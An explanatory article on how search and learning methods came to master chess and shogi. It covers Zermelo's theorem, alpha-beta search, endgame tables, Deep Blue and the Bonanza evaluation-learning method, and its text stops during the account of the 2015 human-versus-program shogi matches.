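# Perfect-information games: how search and learning mastered chess and shogi, and how far the methods carry

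## Perfect information, chess and shogi

In a perfect-information game, every player knows the full state of the game and all the earlier moves when choosing a move. Chess, Go and shogi (the Japanese relative of chess) are the best-known examples, and none of them involves chance. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing designed chess programs around 1950, and programs now play all three games better than any human. Most of their strength comes from search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, combined with a way of judging the positions where the search stops.

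The *state* of a game, or its position, is everything that affects what can happen next. In chess this includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether each king still has the right to castle (a joint move of king and rook), so two boards that look identical can be different positions. A *legal move* takes the game from one position to another. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a chess game of 40 moves by each side lasts 80 plies. The *game tree* has the starting position as its root and a branch for every legal move from each position. Any path from the root to a tip is a complete game.

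Chess is also *deterministic*, since a given move in a given position always leads to the same new position, and *zero-sum*, since one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero.

Shogi and Go share all of these properties. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that some writers also count backgammon as a perfect-information game, because it has dice but hides nothing. Poker has both chance, in the deal, and hidden information, in the other players' cards. (Poker without a house fee is also zero-sum, since the chips only change hands, although Plaat lists it as non-zero-sum.) Information can also be hidden without chance. In the board game Diplomacy, players commit to their moves at the same time, so each has to choose without knowing the others' moves.

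### Backward induction and Zermelo

A small tree shows why these properties matter. Suppose White can play *a* or *b*, Black has two possible replies to each, and the game ends after Black's reply. After *a*, one reply gives a win for White (+1) and the other a win for Black (−1). After *b*, one reply gives a draw (0) and the other a win for White (+1).

The calculation starts at the end of the game. If White has played *a*, Black picks the reply worth −1 over the one worth +1, so *a* is worth −1 to White. If White has played *b*, Black picks the draw, so *b* is worth 0. One ply earlier, White chooses between −1 and 0 and plays *b*, so the starting position is worth 0.

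*Backward induction* assigns values to positions by working back from the end of the game. A finished game has the value of its result. Any other position takes the highest value among the positions one move later if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move. This value is the position's *minimax value*, the result if both sides play perfectly.

The procedure works on a tree of any size, as long as every game ends. The values of the final positions determine the values of the positions just before them, and so on back to the root. So from any chess position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The proof doesn't show which of these is true of the starting position.

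The rule still works in games with dice, but the value before each throw is the average of the values after the possible throws, weighted by their probabilities. Hidden cards are a bigger problem for the rule, because a player who cannot see them does not know which point of the tree the game has reached.

Under the rules of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, every chess game must end, even if the players shuffle their pieces back and forth. A player can claim a draw once a position has occurred three times, and the game is drawn automatically if it occurs a fifth time. There are finitely many positions, so the game can't go on forever. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) includes a proof that these rules do not affect the value of chess, which would be the same if FIDE abolished them or made the second occurrence a draw. Roughly, a player with a forced win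 has no need to revisit a position. Revisiting one doesn't help with the fifty-move rule either, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A sequence that returns to an earlier position can contain neither, so it only brings that draw closer.

Textbooks credit the theorem to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. He did not prove it by backward induction, though many textbooks say he did. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found no such argument in it. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

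Zermelo wanted to define a winning position mathematically, without appealing to a "perfect player". He allowed games to run forever and counted endless games as draws. White can force a win within *r* moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a White win within *r* moves and that include an answer to every deviation Black could make. If no such set exists for any *r*, White can still hold a draw if there is a similar set in which White never loses. Otherwise, Black can force a win.

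Zermelo cared more about how long a win takes. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game, because a player who reaches the same position twice could have played at the first visit as at the second, and won sooner. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected that Black need not reply the same way both times. Zermelo sent him a corrected proof, which is described in *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b* (Larson, 2008). The proof groups the winning positions with White to move by the exact number of moves White needs. If a position needs *r* > 1 moves, then after White's best move Black must have a reply leading to a position that needs exactly *r* − 1, or White could have won faster. So every group from 1 up to the longest win contains at least one position. Since no position belongs to two groups, the longest win cannot take more moves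 than there are positions with White to move.

Larson also finds that the 1913 paper never proves that Black has a winning strategy if White cannot hold out, which is the step now called Zermelo's theorem. László Kalmár gave a full proof in 1928–29 for a much wider class of games. The theorem is therefore secure, but Zermelo deserves somewhat less credit for its proof than he usually gets.

He left the value of the starting position open, and remarked that with an exact answer "chess would of course lose the character of a game at all". Shannon later found a partial answer for an altered game in which players may pass. White plays a winning first move if there is one and otherwise passes. After a pass, Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either, so White can at least draw. The argument does not apply to real chess, which forbids passing and has positions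 where a player loses only because they must move. Few players believe that the starting position is lost for White, but nobody has ruled it out.

### Shogi, and the size of the games

Chess is played on an 8×8 board with 32 pieces. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Captured pieces leave the game for good. Shogi has the same aim but uses a 9×9 board and 40 pieces. Most shogi pieces can *promote*, or switch to a different and usually stronger way of moving, when they move into, within or out of the three rows farthest from their owner. In chess only pawns promote, and only on the last row.

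The rule that most sets shogi apart is the *drop*. A player keeps captured pieces in hand and, on a later turn, may place one on an empty square as their own, unpromoted, instead of moving a piece already on the board. Most restrictions on drops concern pawns. For example, a player may not drop a pawn on a column that already holds one of their own unpromoted pawns, or give checkmate by dropping a pawn.

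Drops enlarge the tree in two ways. First, they add many legal moves. With one piece in hand, there are at most 39 on the board, so at least 42 of the 81 squares are empty. A gold general, which has no special drop restrictions, can be dropped on any of them unless the player is in check. That one piece in hand adds more legal moves than a typical chess position has in total. Second, drops return captured pieces to the board. Captures gradually empty a chessboard, and the number of possible continuations tends to fall, but in shogi every captured piece can come back, so late positions can have more legal moves than early ones. Shogi therefore has no close equivalent to the endgame tables that give chess programs perfect play when only a few pieces are left.

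The table below puts rough numbers on this. The *branching factor* is the number of legal moves in a typical position. The number of chess positions is an estimate John Tromp published in 2021; Plaat gives 10⁴⁷, about two hundred times more.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 35 | 92 | 250 | Plaat |
| Game length in plies | 80 | 115 | 211 | Shannon's assumption for chess; commonly quoted averages for the others |
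| Positions | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁷¹ | 10¹⁷⁰ | Tromp for chess; Plaat for the others |
| Game-tree size | 10¹²³ | 10²²⁶ | 10⁵⁰⁵ | Branching factor to the power of game length |

The rows above the last one are not exact, and even if they were, the last row would be correct only to within a factor of ten. Another common figure for the length of a chess game is 70 plies, which would reduce the size of the tree to 10¹⁰⁸. The order of the three games stays the same under any reasonable choice of inputs.

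The game tree has far more nodes than there are positions because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 5,478 legal positions but 255,168 possible games. A program can avoid a great deal of repeated work by recognising positions it has already searched.

### Beating opponents and measuring strength

The claim that computers have "mastered" a game can mean that a program beats the best humans, that it beats every other program, or that someone has solved the game. These milestones can be decades apart.

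IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. By 2017, the strongest shogi programs had overtaken the strongest humans. Beating every other program gets harder as programs improve, and this year's best engine (a program that chooses moves in a game) may lose heavily to next year's. Being the best engine also doesn't show how close it is to perfect play.

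Both kinds of comparison use the *Elo rating*, a scale of playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With a lead of 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. With a lead of 44 points the power is about 0.776, and the expected score is 56%. Zermelo turns up here as well: in 1929 he published a method for ranking chess players that has the same mathematical form.

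An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be much higher than the chance of winning. A player who scores 56% over a hundred games may have won 56 and lost 44, or won 12 and drawn 88, and matches between strong engines tend to have many draws. Small rating differences also take many games to detect. If every game has a winner, a rating difference estimated from a hundred games has a standard error of about 35 points, so a measured lead of 44 could easily be luck.

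The scale is also relative, and no number on it marks perfect play. The formula uses only differences between ratings, which come from results within a particular pool of players, so a rating from engine matches does not translate directly into a human one.

### Solved games

Solving a game means proving its value. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three grades of solution. An *ultra-weak* solution gives the value of the starting position, but not necessarily a strategy that achieves it. A *weak* solution adds such a strategy for both players, which a computer can carry out with reasonable resources. A *strong* solution covers every position that could arise, including those reached only through blunders.

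In 2007, after a sixteen-year project, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Othello, the disc-flipping game on an 8×8 board, followed in 2023. Programs had been stronger than the best human Othello players since the 1990s, about a quarter of a century before the proof.

Takizawa's proof began with the positions that have 50 empty squares, reached after ten plies. Of these, 2,958,551 have at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once. Takizawa used Edax, an existing Othello engine, to estimate the value of each, then selected 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. So few are enough because a proof that one player can hold the draw needs only one good move at each of that player's turns, though it must cover every legal reply by the opponent. Edax confirmed all 2,587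 estimates by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

The resulting program never loses, but it is not guaranteed to find the win if its opponent blunders. The proof also rests on a very long computation, so a hardware fault is possible. Takizawa ran most of it on error-correcting memory and published the data and code, so anyone can recompute the parts they doubt.

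Chess has been solved only in reduced or altered forms. In *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, Mhalla and Prost (2013) weakly solved a version on a 5×5 board. They showed that it is a draw, with a proof short enough to check by hand. They did most of the work on ordinary laptops with an adapted version of the chess engine Stockfish, and found positions that Stockfish evaluated incorrectly. Losing chess, which is a win for White, uses the full board, but players must capture whenever they can, so there are fewer moves to search.

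Standard chess remained unsolved in all three senses as of December 2026, apart from positions with at most seven pieces. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that it "will be fully solved one day", arguing that very few chess moves are not stupid. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, partly agrees, since engines do discard most moves quickly. But a proof has to refute even the moves that an engine drops because they look bad. Much of the computation for Othello dealt with positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, and Takizawa concluded that no estimated lead, however large, justifies skipping the proof.

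Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough. Faster computers alone may not be enough because chess has so many positions. The Othello search covered the equivalent of one position in seven billion. If chess allowed the same saving, which nobody has shown, solving it would still require searching about 7 × 10³⁴ positions, nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many as for Othello.

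## Looking ahead with minimax and alpha-beta search

Backward induction would give the value of any chess position, but the game tree is far too large to work through. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that there are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. He wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This figure is far too low, since the division gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but rejected it because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

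Shannon's alternative was to look only a few moves ahead and estimate who stands better there. The positions where the search stops are its *leaves*. An *evaluation function* gives each leaf a score, and backward induction then treats these scores as results. Shannon's example adds up each side's pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A king counts 200, more than everything else together. The function then subtracts half a point for each pawn with one of three common weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The position's score is White's total minus Black's. Shannon guessed the smaller weights, but many later programs learned theirs.

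### All moves or selected moves

Shannon described two kinds of program. *Type A* examines every legal move down to a fixed depth, while *type B* examines only the moves that look promising and follows forcing lines further than quiet ones.

Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side already lead to about 10⁹ positions, so at a microsecond per position, the program would need more than 16 minutes for each move. The fixed depth also makes the scores unreliable. If a line stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move. A type B program would search on until the position is quiet, with no exchange under way, and would save time by skipping pointless moves. Human masters seemed to work like this. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud over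 a position, and in the session that Shannon reproduces, the player considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all.

Most early programmers agreed with Shannon. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the more popular approach until the 1970s, when type A programs became stronger. A type B program has to recognise a good move before searching it, and missing one at the wrong moment can lose the game. Shannon saw this danger, noting that a move that leaves a piece open to capture looks like a blunder but is often very strong.

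Cray Blitz, which won the computer world championship in 1983, started out as a selective program. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, reports that the time saved by selective search was often not worth the risk, and that a faster computer let the programmers switch to a less selective search. In 1980, Belle had convincingly beaten Chaos, one of the last selective programs, in a playoff for the same title. This result also suggests that less selective search was better, although Belle's special chess hardware makes the comparison uneven.

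Searching every move to a useful depth became practical largely because of *alpha-beta search*, which skips only branches that provably cannot change the choice of move.

### Alpha-beta search by hand

Suppose White can play *A*, *B* or *C*, and Black has three replies to each. The search stops after Black's reply, and higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What White can count on |
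|---|---|---|
| *A* | 5, 7, 6 | 5 |
| *B* | 3, –, – | at most 3 |
| *C* | 8, 4, 9 | at most 4 |

The program starts with *A* and reads all three leaves. Black would choose the reply with the lowest score, 5, so *A* is worth 5. Black's first reply to *B* scores 3. Black will choose that reply or a lower-scoring one, so *B* is worth at most 3. White can already get 5 from *A*, so the program skips the other two leaves under *B*. Black's first reply to *C* scores 8, so *C* could still be better than *A*. The second scores 4, which rules that out, and the program skips the last leaf. It has read six of the nine leaves and returns 5.

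Full minimax would also return 5. But the values of *B* and *C* are only upper limits, so the search does not establish which of them is second best.

The order in which the program examines moves determines how much work it saves. If it had examined the reply worth 4 first after *C*, it would have needed to evaluate only five leaves. If it had started with *C*, then tried *A*, and reached the 3 only as the last reply to *B*, it could have needed all nine.

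In a deeper tree, the program carries two numbers from position to position. *Alpha* is the score White can already guarantee on the way to the current position, and *beta* is the score Black can already hold White to.

1. Start at the root with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity.
2. If the game is over, return its result. If the search has reached its depth limit, return the evaluation function's score.
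3. Otherwise, take the first legal move, and search the position after it with the current alpha and beta and one ply less to go.
4. If it is White's turn, raise alpha to the returned score when that score is higher. If it is Black's turn, lower beta to the returned score when that score is lower.
5. If alpha is now at least as high as beta, stop searching this position. This is a *cutoff*. Otherwise, go on to the next move.
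6. Return the best score found for the player to move. At the root, play the move that produced it.

In the example, alpha is 5 once the program has finished with *A*. The first reply to *B* lowers beta to 3, which is below alpha and so causes the cutoff. Since the program passes both numbers down the tree, a score that White has secured at the root can also cause a cutoff three plies further down. Some early versions passed down only one of the two bounds and missed these *deep* cutoffs.

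The idea goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, in the 1950s. He recommended it to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but did not persuade him.

### The best case

Alpha-beta search saves the most when the program tries the best move first in every position. For a tree with *b* moves in each position and a depth of *d* plies, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that the number of leaves it must read is then

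b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. No other method of finding the minimax value of such a tree can manage with fewer.

The two powers in the formula count the leaves in two proofs. A proof that the root is worth at least 5 to White, like the proof for Othello, needs only one good move at each of White's turns. It branches only on Black's turns, so it has b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. A proof that the root is worth at most 5 must cover every White move and one good reply to each, so it has b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. Both proofs include the line of best play, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting its leaf twice. For the small tree above, it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

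With 35 moves per position, a tree of 8 plies has 2.25 trillion leaves, of which alpha-beta search examines about 3 million in the best case. With 80 moves, at the low end of the usual estimates for shogi, the figures are 1.7 quadrillion and about 82 million. Good pruning can therefore nearly double the search depth for a given number of leaves examined. In chess, the best-case count grows unevenly with depth, increasing 18-fold from 8 to 9 plies but not quite doubling from 9 to 10.

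### Approaching the best case

With *iterative deepening*, a program searches to 1 ply, then starts again and searches to 2, then 3, and so on until time runs out. Each search is several times as large as the one before, so the earlier ones add perhaps a fifth to the total work. The program always has a move ready, and the results of each search suggest which moves to try first in the next.

The program keeps those suggestions in a *transposition table*, which stores the positions it has searched with their scores, search depths and best moves. When a *transposition*, a different order of moves, leads back to a stored position, the program can often reuse the score. Where the table has no suggestion, *move ordering* relies on rules of thumb. Captures usually come first, especially a less valuable piece taking a more valuable one, followed by moves that have caused cutoffs elsewhere in the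 tree.

Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well this works in three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. When a cutoff occurred in a deeply searched position, the first move tried caused it over 90–95% of the time. Near the leaves, where the table no longer helps, the rate fell to about 90% in chess and checkers and 75% in Othello. Most of the tree lies near the leaves, so there was still room for improvement.

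Transpositions also allow a program to search fewer positions than Knuth and Moore's minimum, because their formula counts duplicate positions separately. Merging the duplicates shrank the smallest possible tree about fourfold in chess at a depth of 9 plies, and ninefold in checkers at 15 plies.

By the mid-1990s, published comparisons showed chess programs searching 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the theoretical minimum. Plaat and colleagues thought these figures made the programs look too efficient. Odd search depths favor the programs, because many of the positions added in the last ply need all their moves searched, whatever the order. The minimum itself was also too high. It counted the work of searching the first move that caused a cutoff, when another move might have caused one with a smaller search. A series of checks (attacks on the king), for example, leaves the opponent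 few legal replies and so produces a small tree.

### Shortcuts that can fail

Move ordering changes how much computation a search needs but not its result. Engines also use methods that do change the result, usually for the better.

*Quiescence search* is the modern form of Shannon's rule about quiet positions. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program keeps searching captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet. The player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current score. This corrects the false nine-point lead in the exchange of queens, but the program must examine many extra positions.

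Quiescence search does not eliminate the *horizon effect*. Suppose an engine searches four plies ahead, and its bishop has no escape, so the opponent can win it by the fourth ply. The engine can offer a pawn that forces an immediate reply, which uses up two plies and pushes the loss of the bishop past the depth limit. The search now returns a loss of one point instead of three, so the engine gives away the pawn. On the next move it faces the same problem, and it may give away another pawn before losing the bishop anyway. Quiescence search catches the loss only if the bishop is already open to capture at the leaf. If the opponent still needs a quiet move to complete the trap, a search limited to captures misses it. A deeper search finds more of these threats, but some will always lie past the depth limit.

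*Null-move pruning* saves time by supposing that the player whose turn it is passes, even though the rules forbid it. The program searches the position after the pass to a reduced depth. If the passing player's score is still high enough to cause a cutoff, the program assumes that some legal move would do at least as well and skips the full search of the original position.

The assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes things worse. Take a White king on c6, a White pawn on d6 and a Black king on c8 (the letter gives the column and the number the row). White wins if Black is to move, because the Black king must move aside and the pawn can advance and promote, but the game is a draw if White is to move. If White has a draw elsewhere in the tree, a null-move search will let Black pass, find only another draw, and prune the position, missing White's win. Many engines therefore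 switch the method off when a player has only a king and pawns. Zugzwang is much rarer in shogi, because a player with a piece in hand can usually drop it somewhere harmless.

*Late-move reductions* rely on the move ordering. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move turns out better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth. This can fail when a quiet move far down the list has a benefit that appears only at full depth. The shallow search then gives the move a poor score, so the program doesn't search it again. Unlike a type B program, however, it has not ruled the move out. The reduced search gets deeper as the whole search does, and it may still find the benefit.

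With these methods, an engine searches fewer positions than it would need to prove the minimax value, so its result is no longer guaranteed to be that value. The methods also make Shannon's distinction less clear. Most engines are now closest to type A because they search every move at least a little, but they search some moves far more than others.

### Endgame tables

When few pieces remain, exact results can replace the estimates. An *endgame table* gives the value of every position with a given set of pieces, much like a small version of Shannon's dictionary. Programmers build it by *retrograde analysis*, which works backwards from checkmate.

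1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

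Captures and promotions lead to positions with a different set of pieces, so the tables for those positions have to be built first. When an engine's search reaches a position in a table, it can use the exact value and search no deeper from that position.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tables for seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, in 2018. revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. In the longest ending, White needs 1,034 plies to force a winning capture. In a real game, Black could claim a draw long before that under the fifty-move rule.

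Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about ninety, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table, built by Marc Bourzutschky, for positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path on the same column. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to the finished seven-piece tables, so the computation can avoid most of the other eight-piece endings. The partial table takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach.

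De Man has since written a program that could generate the full eight-piece set. In May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he estimated that the set's 2,520 tables would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He did not expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030. He had generated two, including one for the unlikely case of six knights and a king against a bare king. The computing was starting to look manageable, and he saw finding someone to store the files as the real problem.

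### Deep Blue

At a 1984 conference, a panel of computer chess experts discussed when a machine would become the unassailable expert at the game. Monty Newborn said in five years, Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt said around the end of the century, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

One of the original aims of the project behind Deep Blue, Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe how these divided the tree. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further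 and passed their positions to the chips. The chips typically searched the last four or five plies and added a quiescence search.

Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue as a whole averaged 126 million, well below the 200 million that popular accounts often give. In three minutes, it examined all moves to an average depth of 12.2 plies. Pruning made this depth possible. With 35 moves per position, a tree of 12 plies has 3.4 × 10¹⁸ leaves, which would have taken Deep Blue about 850 years to search. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines only 3.7 billion of them, which would take about half a minute.

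Deep Blue spent much of the remaining time on *selective extensions*, which search forcing lines more deeply. A forced move, one clearly better than all the alternatives, earned credit in steps of a quarter of a ply. Once a line had collected enough credit, the program used some of it to search that line deeper. A single threat might not add any depth, but a chain of threats could add a lot. The program kept separate credit for each player, because lines where both sides kept making forced moves could otherwise have grown without end. In one test, a smaller version of Deep Blue searched a position from the second game of the 1997 match to a nominal 12 plies, and Campbell and colleagues estimated that its longest lines reached 29 to 39 plies. The extensions made the rest of the search about two plies shallower.

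Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning, because its designers wanted to guard against simple oversights and thought the early evidence for the method was too weak. They later conceded that such pruning might have improved the search significantly. They did use null moves to detect threats, since a player who would lose quickly after passing must be facing one.

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996, when it had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. Deep Blue won the opening game, and the score was level after four, but Kasparov won the last two games and the match by 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

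Deep Blue had more than twice as many chips by then, but the team had spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. They redesigned it and raised the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. One of these, which gave a rook some credit for a column that its own pawn might soon open, was critical in the second game. Grandmasters also prepared the machine's openings by hand, and a database of 700,000 games guided it when that preparation ran out, but the endgame tables hardly mattered.

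Smaller test matches also suggest that the gain did not come only from having more chips. Before the first Kasparov match, a version with 24 chips scored 2½ out of 6 against three grandmasters. Before the second match, a version with 24 of the new chips scored 3 out of 4 against two other grandmasters. This evidence is weak, because the new chips were also somewhat faster and there were only ten games, played against different opponents.

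The 1997 match showed that a machine could beat the reigning world champion over six games at normal tournament speed. It did not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, with a standard error of roughly 100. It also left open what search could do without human knowledge of chess, since people had chosen the features, set most of their weights and prepared the openings.

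Deep Blue and Kasparov never played again, though a longer series might have settled which was stronger. According to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, Hsu later wrote that he had got the rights to build a bigger machine independently of IBM and that Kasparov refused to play it.

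## How programs learned to judge positions

Deep Blue's designers set most of its evaluation weights by hand. Shogi programmers found a way to learn weights from game records instead, and by 2013 the world computer shogi champion had more than 40 million weights. In 2018, a shogi programmer designed a small neural network that has since replaced the handmade evaluation in Stockfish, the strongest chess engine.

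### Linear evaluation

A *linear* evaluation function multiplies each feature of a position by a weight and adds up the results:

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Shannon's formula scores a position by adding up the differences between White and Black, each multiplied by a weight. If White has one more knight than Black, two fewer pawns and eight more legal moves, Shannon's weights of 3, 1 and 0.1 give a score of v = 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8, so White is ahead by the equivalent of 1.8 pawns.

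The sum is quick to compute, but each feature counts the same whatever else is on the board. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) show in *PAWN* that a chess piece's value depends on the rest of the board. They defined a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish's score when they removed the piece, and trained networks to predict about 12 million such values. Networks that received only the piece's type, colour and square predicted a value of 5.4 pawns for a black bishop on g7 in two quite different positions. A network that also received the whole board predicted 4.5 pawns for the bishop facing a solid chain of white pawns, and 9.5 for the one supporting an attack along an open diagonal.

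A linear function can make the same distinction if it has a separate feature for each combination, such as a bishop on g7 with an enemy pawn on d4, but the number of combinations is a problem. Chess programmers made good progress with a few thousand features, but shogi programmers needed far more.

In shogi, a piece's value depends heavily on where the kings are and what each player has in hand. A player who is well behind on material can still win by dropping the right pieces next to the enemy king. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, note that material matters less than in chess, especially late in the game. A shogi program therefore relies more on the rest of its evaluation function. Just the pairings of a king's square with the type, owner and location of one other piece require 81 × 1,476 = 119,556 features before merging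 mirror images, which is too many weights to set by hand.

Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning computer shogi champion, YSS, lost a 15-minute game to an amateur, Yukio Kato. Weak evaluation was one reason, but shogi also has a larger game tree than chess, and its programmers had far smaller budgets than IBM.

### The Bonanza method

Kunihito Hoki began writing the shogi program Bonanza in 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. Hoki described its training in *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006). Bonanza had learned more than 10,000 weights from about 60,000 games between experts. Hoki and Kaneko describe a later version.

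1. Take a position from an expert game. Run a very shallow search, one ply plus a quiescence search, to score every legal move with the current weights. For each move, store the leaf that its score came from.
2. Compare the expert's move with each of the others. If the expert's move scores *x* points more than another move, add a penalty of 1 / (1 + e^(0.0273*x*)). A pawn is worth about 120 points on this scale. The penalty is 0.06 if the expert's move is 100 points ahead, 0.5 if the two are level and 0.94 if it is 100 points behind.
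3. Add up the penalties over all positions, and work out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the total. This is the sign of the *gradient*.
4. Move each weight by at most one unit in that direction. After 32 such adjustments, return to step 1, because the new weights may lead the search to different leaves.

The total penalty is roughly the number of moves that the program scores higher than the expert's. The gradient is easy to compute because each score is the evaluation of one stored leaf. If a gold general stands beside its king at the leaf for the expert's move, but not at the leaf for a move that scored too high, the method raises the weight for that arrangement.

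Programmers had fitted weights to expert moves before, including for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, but on a much smaller scale. Gerald Tesauro's method, published in 2001, adjusted fewer than 200 weights. When Hoki and Kaneko tried it on the 13 piece values in shogi, all the values kept growing together, because doubling every weight can reduce the penalty without changing which move scores highest. They prevented this by fixing the sum of the piece values at 6,500. The one-unit steps solved another problem, that the gradients for common and rare features differed by a factor of more than ten million.

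The full evaluation function had about 46.7 million weights, counting mirror images once.

| Feature | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces of each type | 13 |
| One king and one other piece | 60,876 |
| Both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| One king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

Hoki and Kaneko trained the program on 4.5 million moves from 47,566 games, most of them between professionals. Even so, many combinations appeared rarely or never. A further penalty on the size of the weights kept 96.3% of them at zero. Without this penalty, the program began to memorise the training games, and after about 50 rounds it got worse at predicting moves in other games.

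Training took about a week on one workstation. The program then chose the professional's move in 37% of positions from 1,000 new games. This result is better than it may sound, because many positions have more than one good move and the test used the same shallow search as the training.

Playing strength is a better test. At search depths of two to eight plies, the full version won 75–85% of its games against a version without the features for a king and two other pieces. It won 78–94% against a copy of itself that searched one ply less. The extra features therefore improved play nearly as much as an extra ply of search.

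The quality of the training games mattered less than one might expect. Hoki and Kaneko trained other versions of the program on fast games between amateurs and played them against the version trained on stronger players' games. The version trained on the weakest amateurs' games won 33% of the time, and those trained on games by the two strongest groups of amateurs won 42–43%. The program could play better than the people it imitated because it searched much more deeply in play than in training.

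Hoki published Bonanza's source code in 2009. From then until 2013, no program with a conventional handmade evaluation function finished in the top five at the world championship. GPS Shogi had used a handmade function until 2008 and had not reached the top five in the previous three championships. In 2009 it switched to a variant of the Bonanza method and won.

### Matches against professionals

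In March 2007 Bonanza played Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. Each side had two hours, then a minute per move. Bonanza resigned after 112 moves, but Watanabe said he could have lost if the program had made some defensive moves before starting its final attack. In 2008 he expected to keep beating programs for another ten years.

In 2010 a system called Akara, in which Bonanza and three other programs voted on each move, beat the women's champion Ichiyo Shimizu. The main series of matches, the Denou-sen, began in January 2012, when the program Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired former champion.

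In 2013 five shogi programs each played one game against an active professional, winning three, losing one and drawing one. All five had learned to evaluate positions with a variant of the Bonanza method or a method influenced by it. Some also used a lot of hardware. GPS Shogi ran on more than 600 computers and searched 280 million positions per second when it beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the ten or so players in the top professional class.

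The programs won 4–1 in 2014, even though the conditions were more favourable to the humans. Each program ran on a single six-core processor, and its programmer could not change it after the qualifying tournament, while the professionals could practise against it.

The professionals won 3–2 in 2015, but two of their wins exploited flaws in the programs that had little to do with normal play. Selene could not handle an opponent who declined to promote a bishop, and lost by leaving its king in check. AWAKE fell into a trap that amateurs had already discovered, and its programmer resigned after 21 moves.

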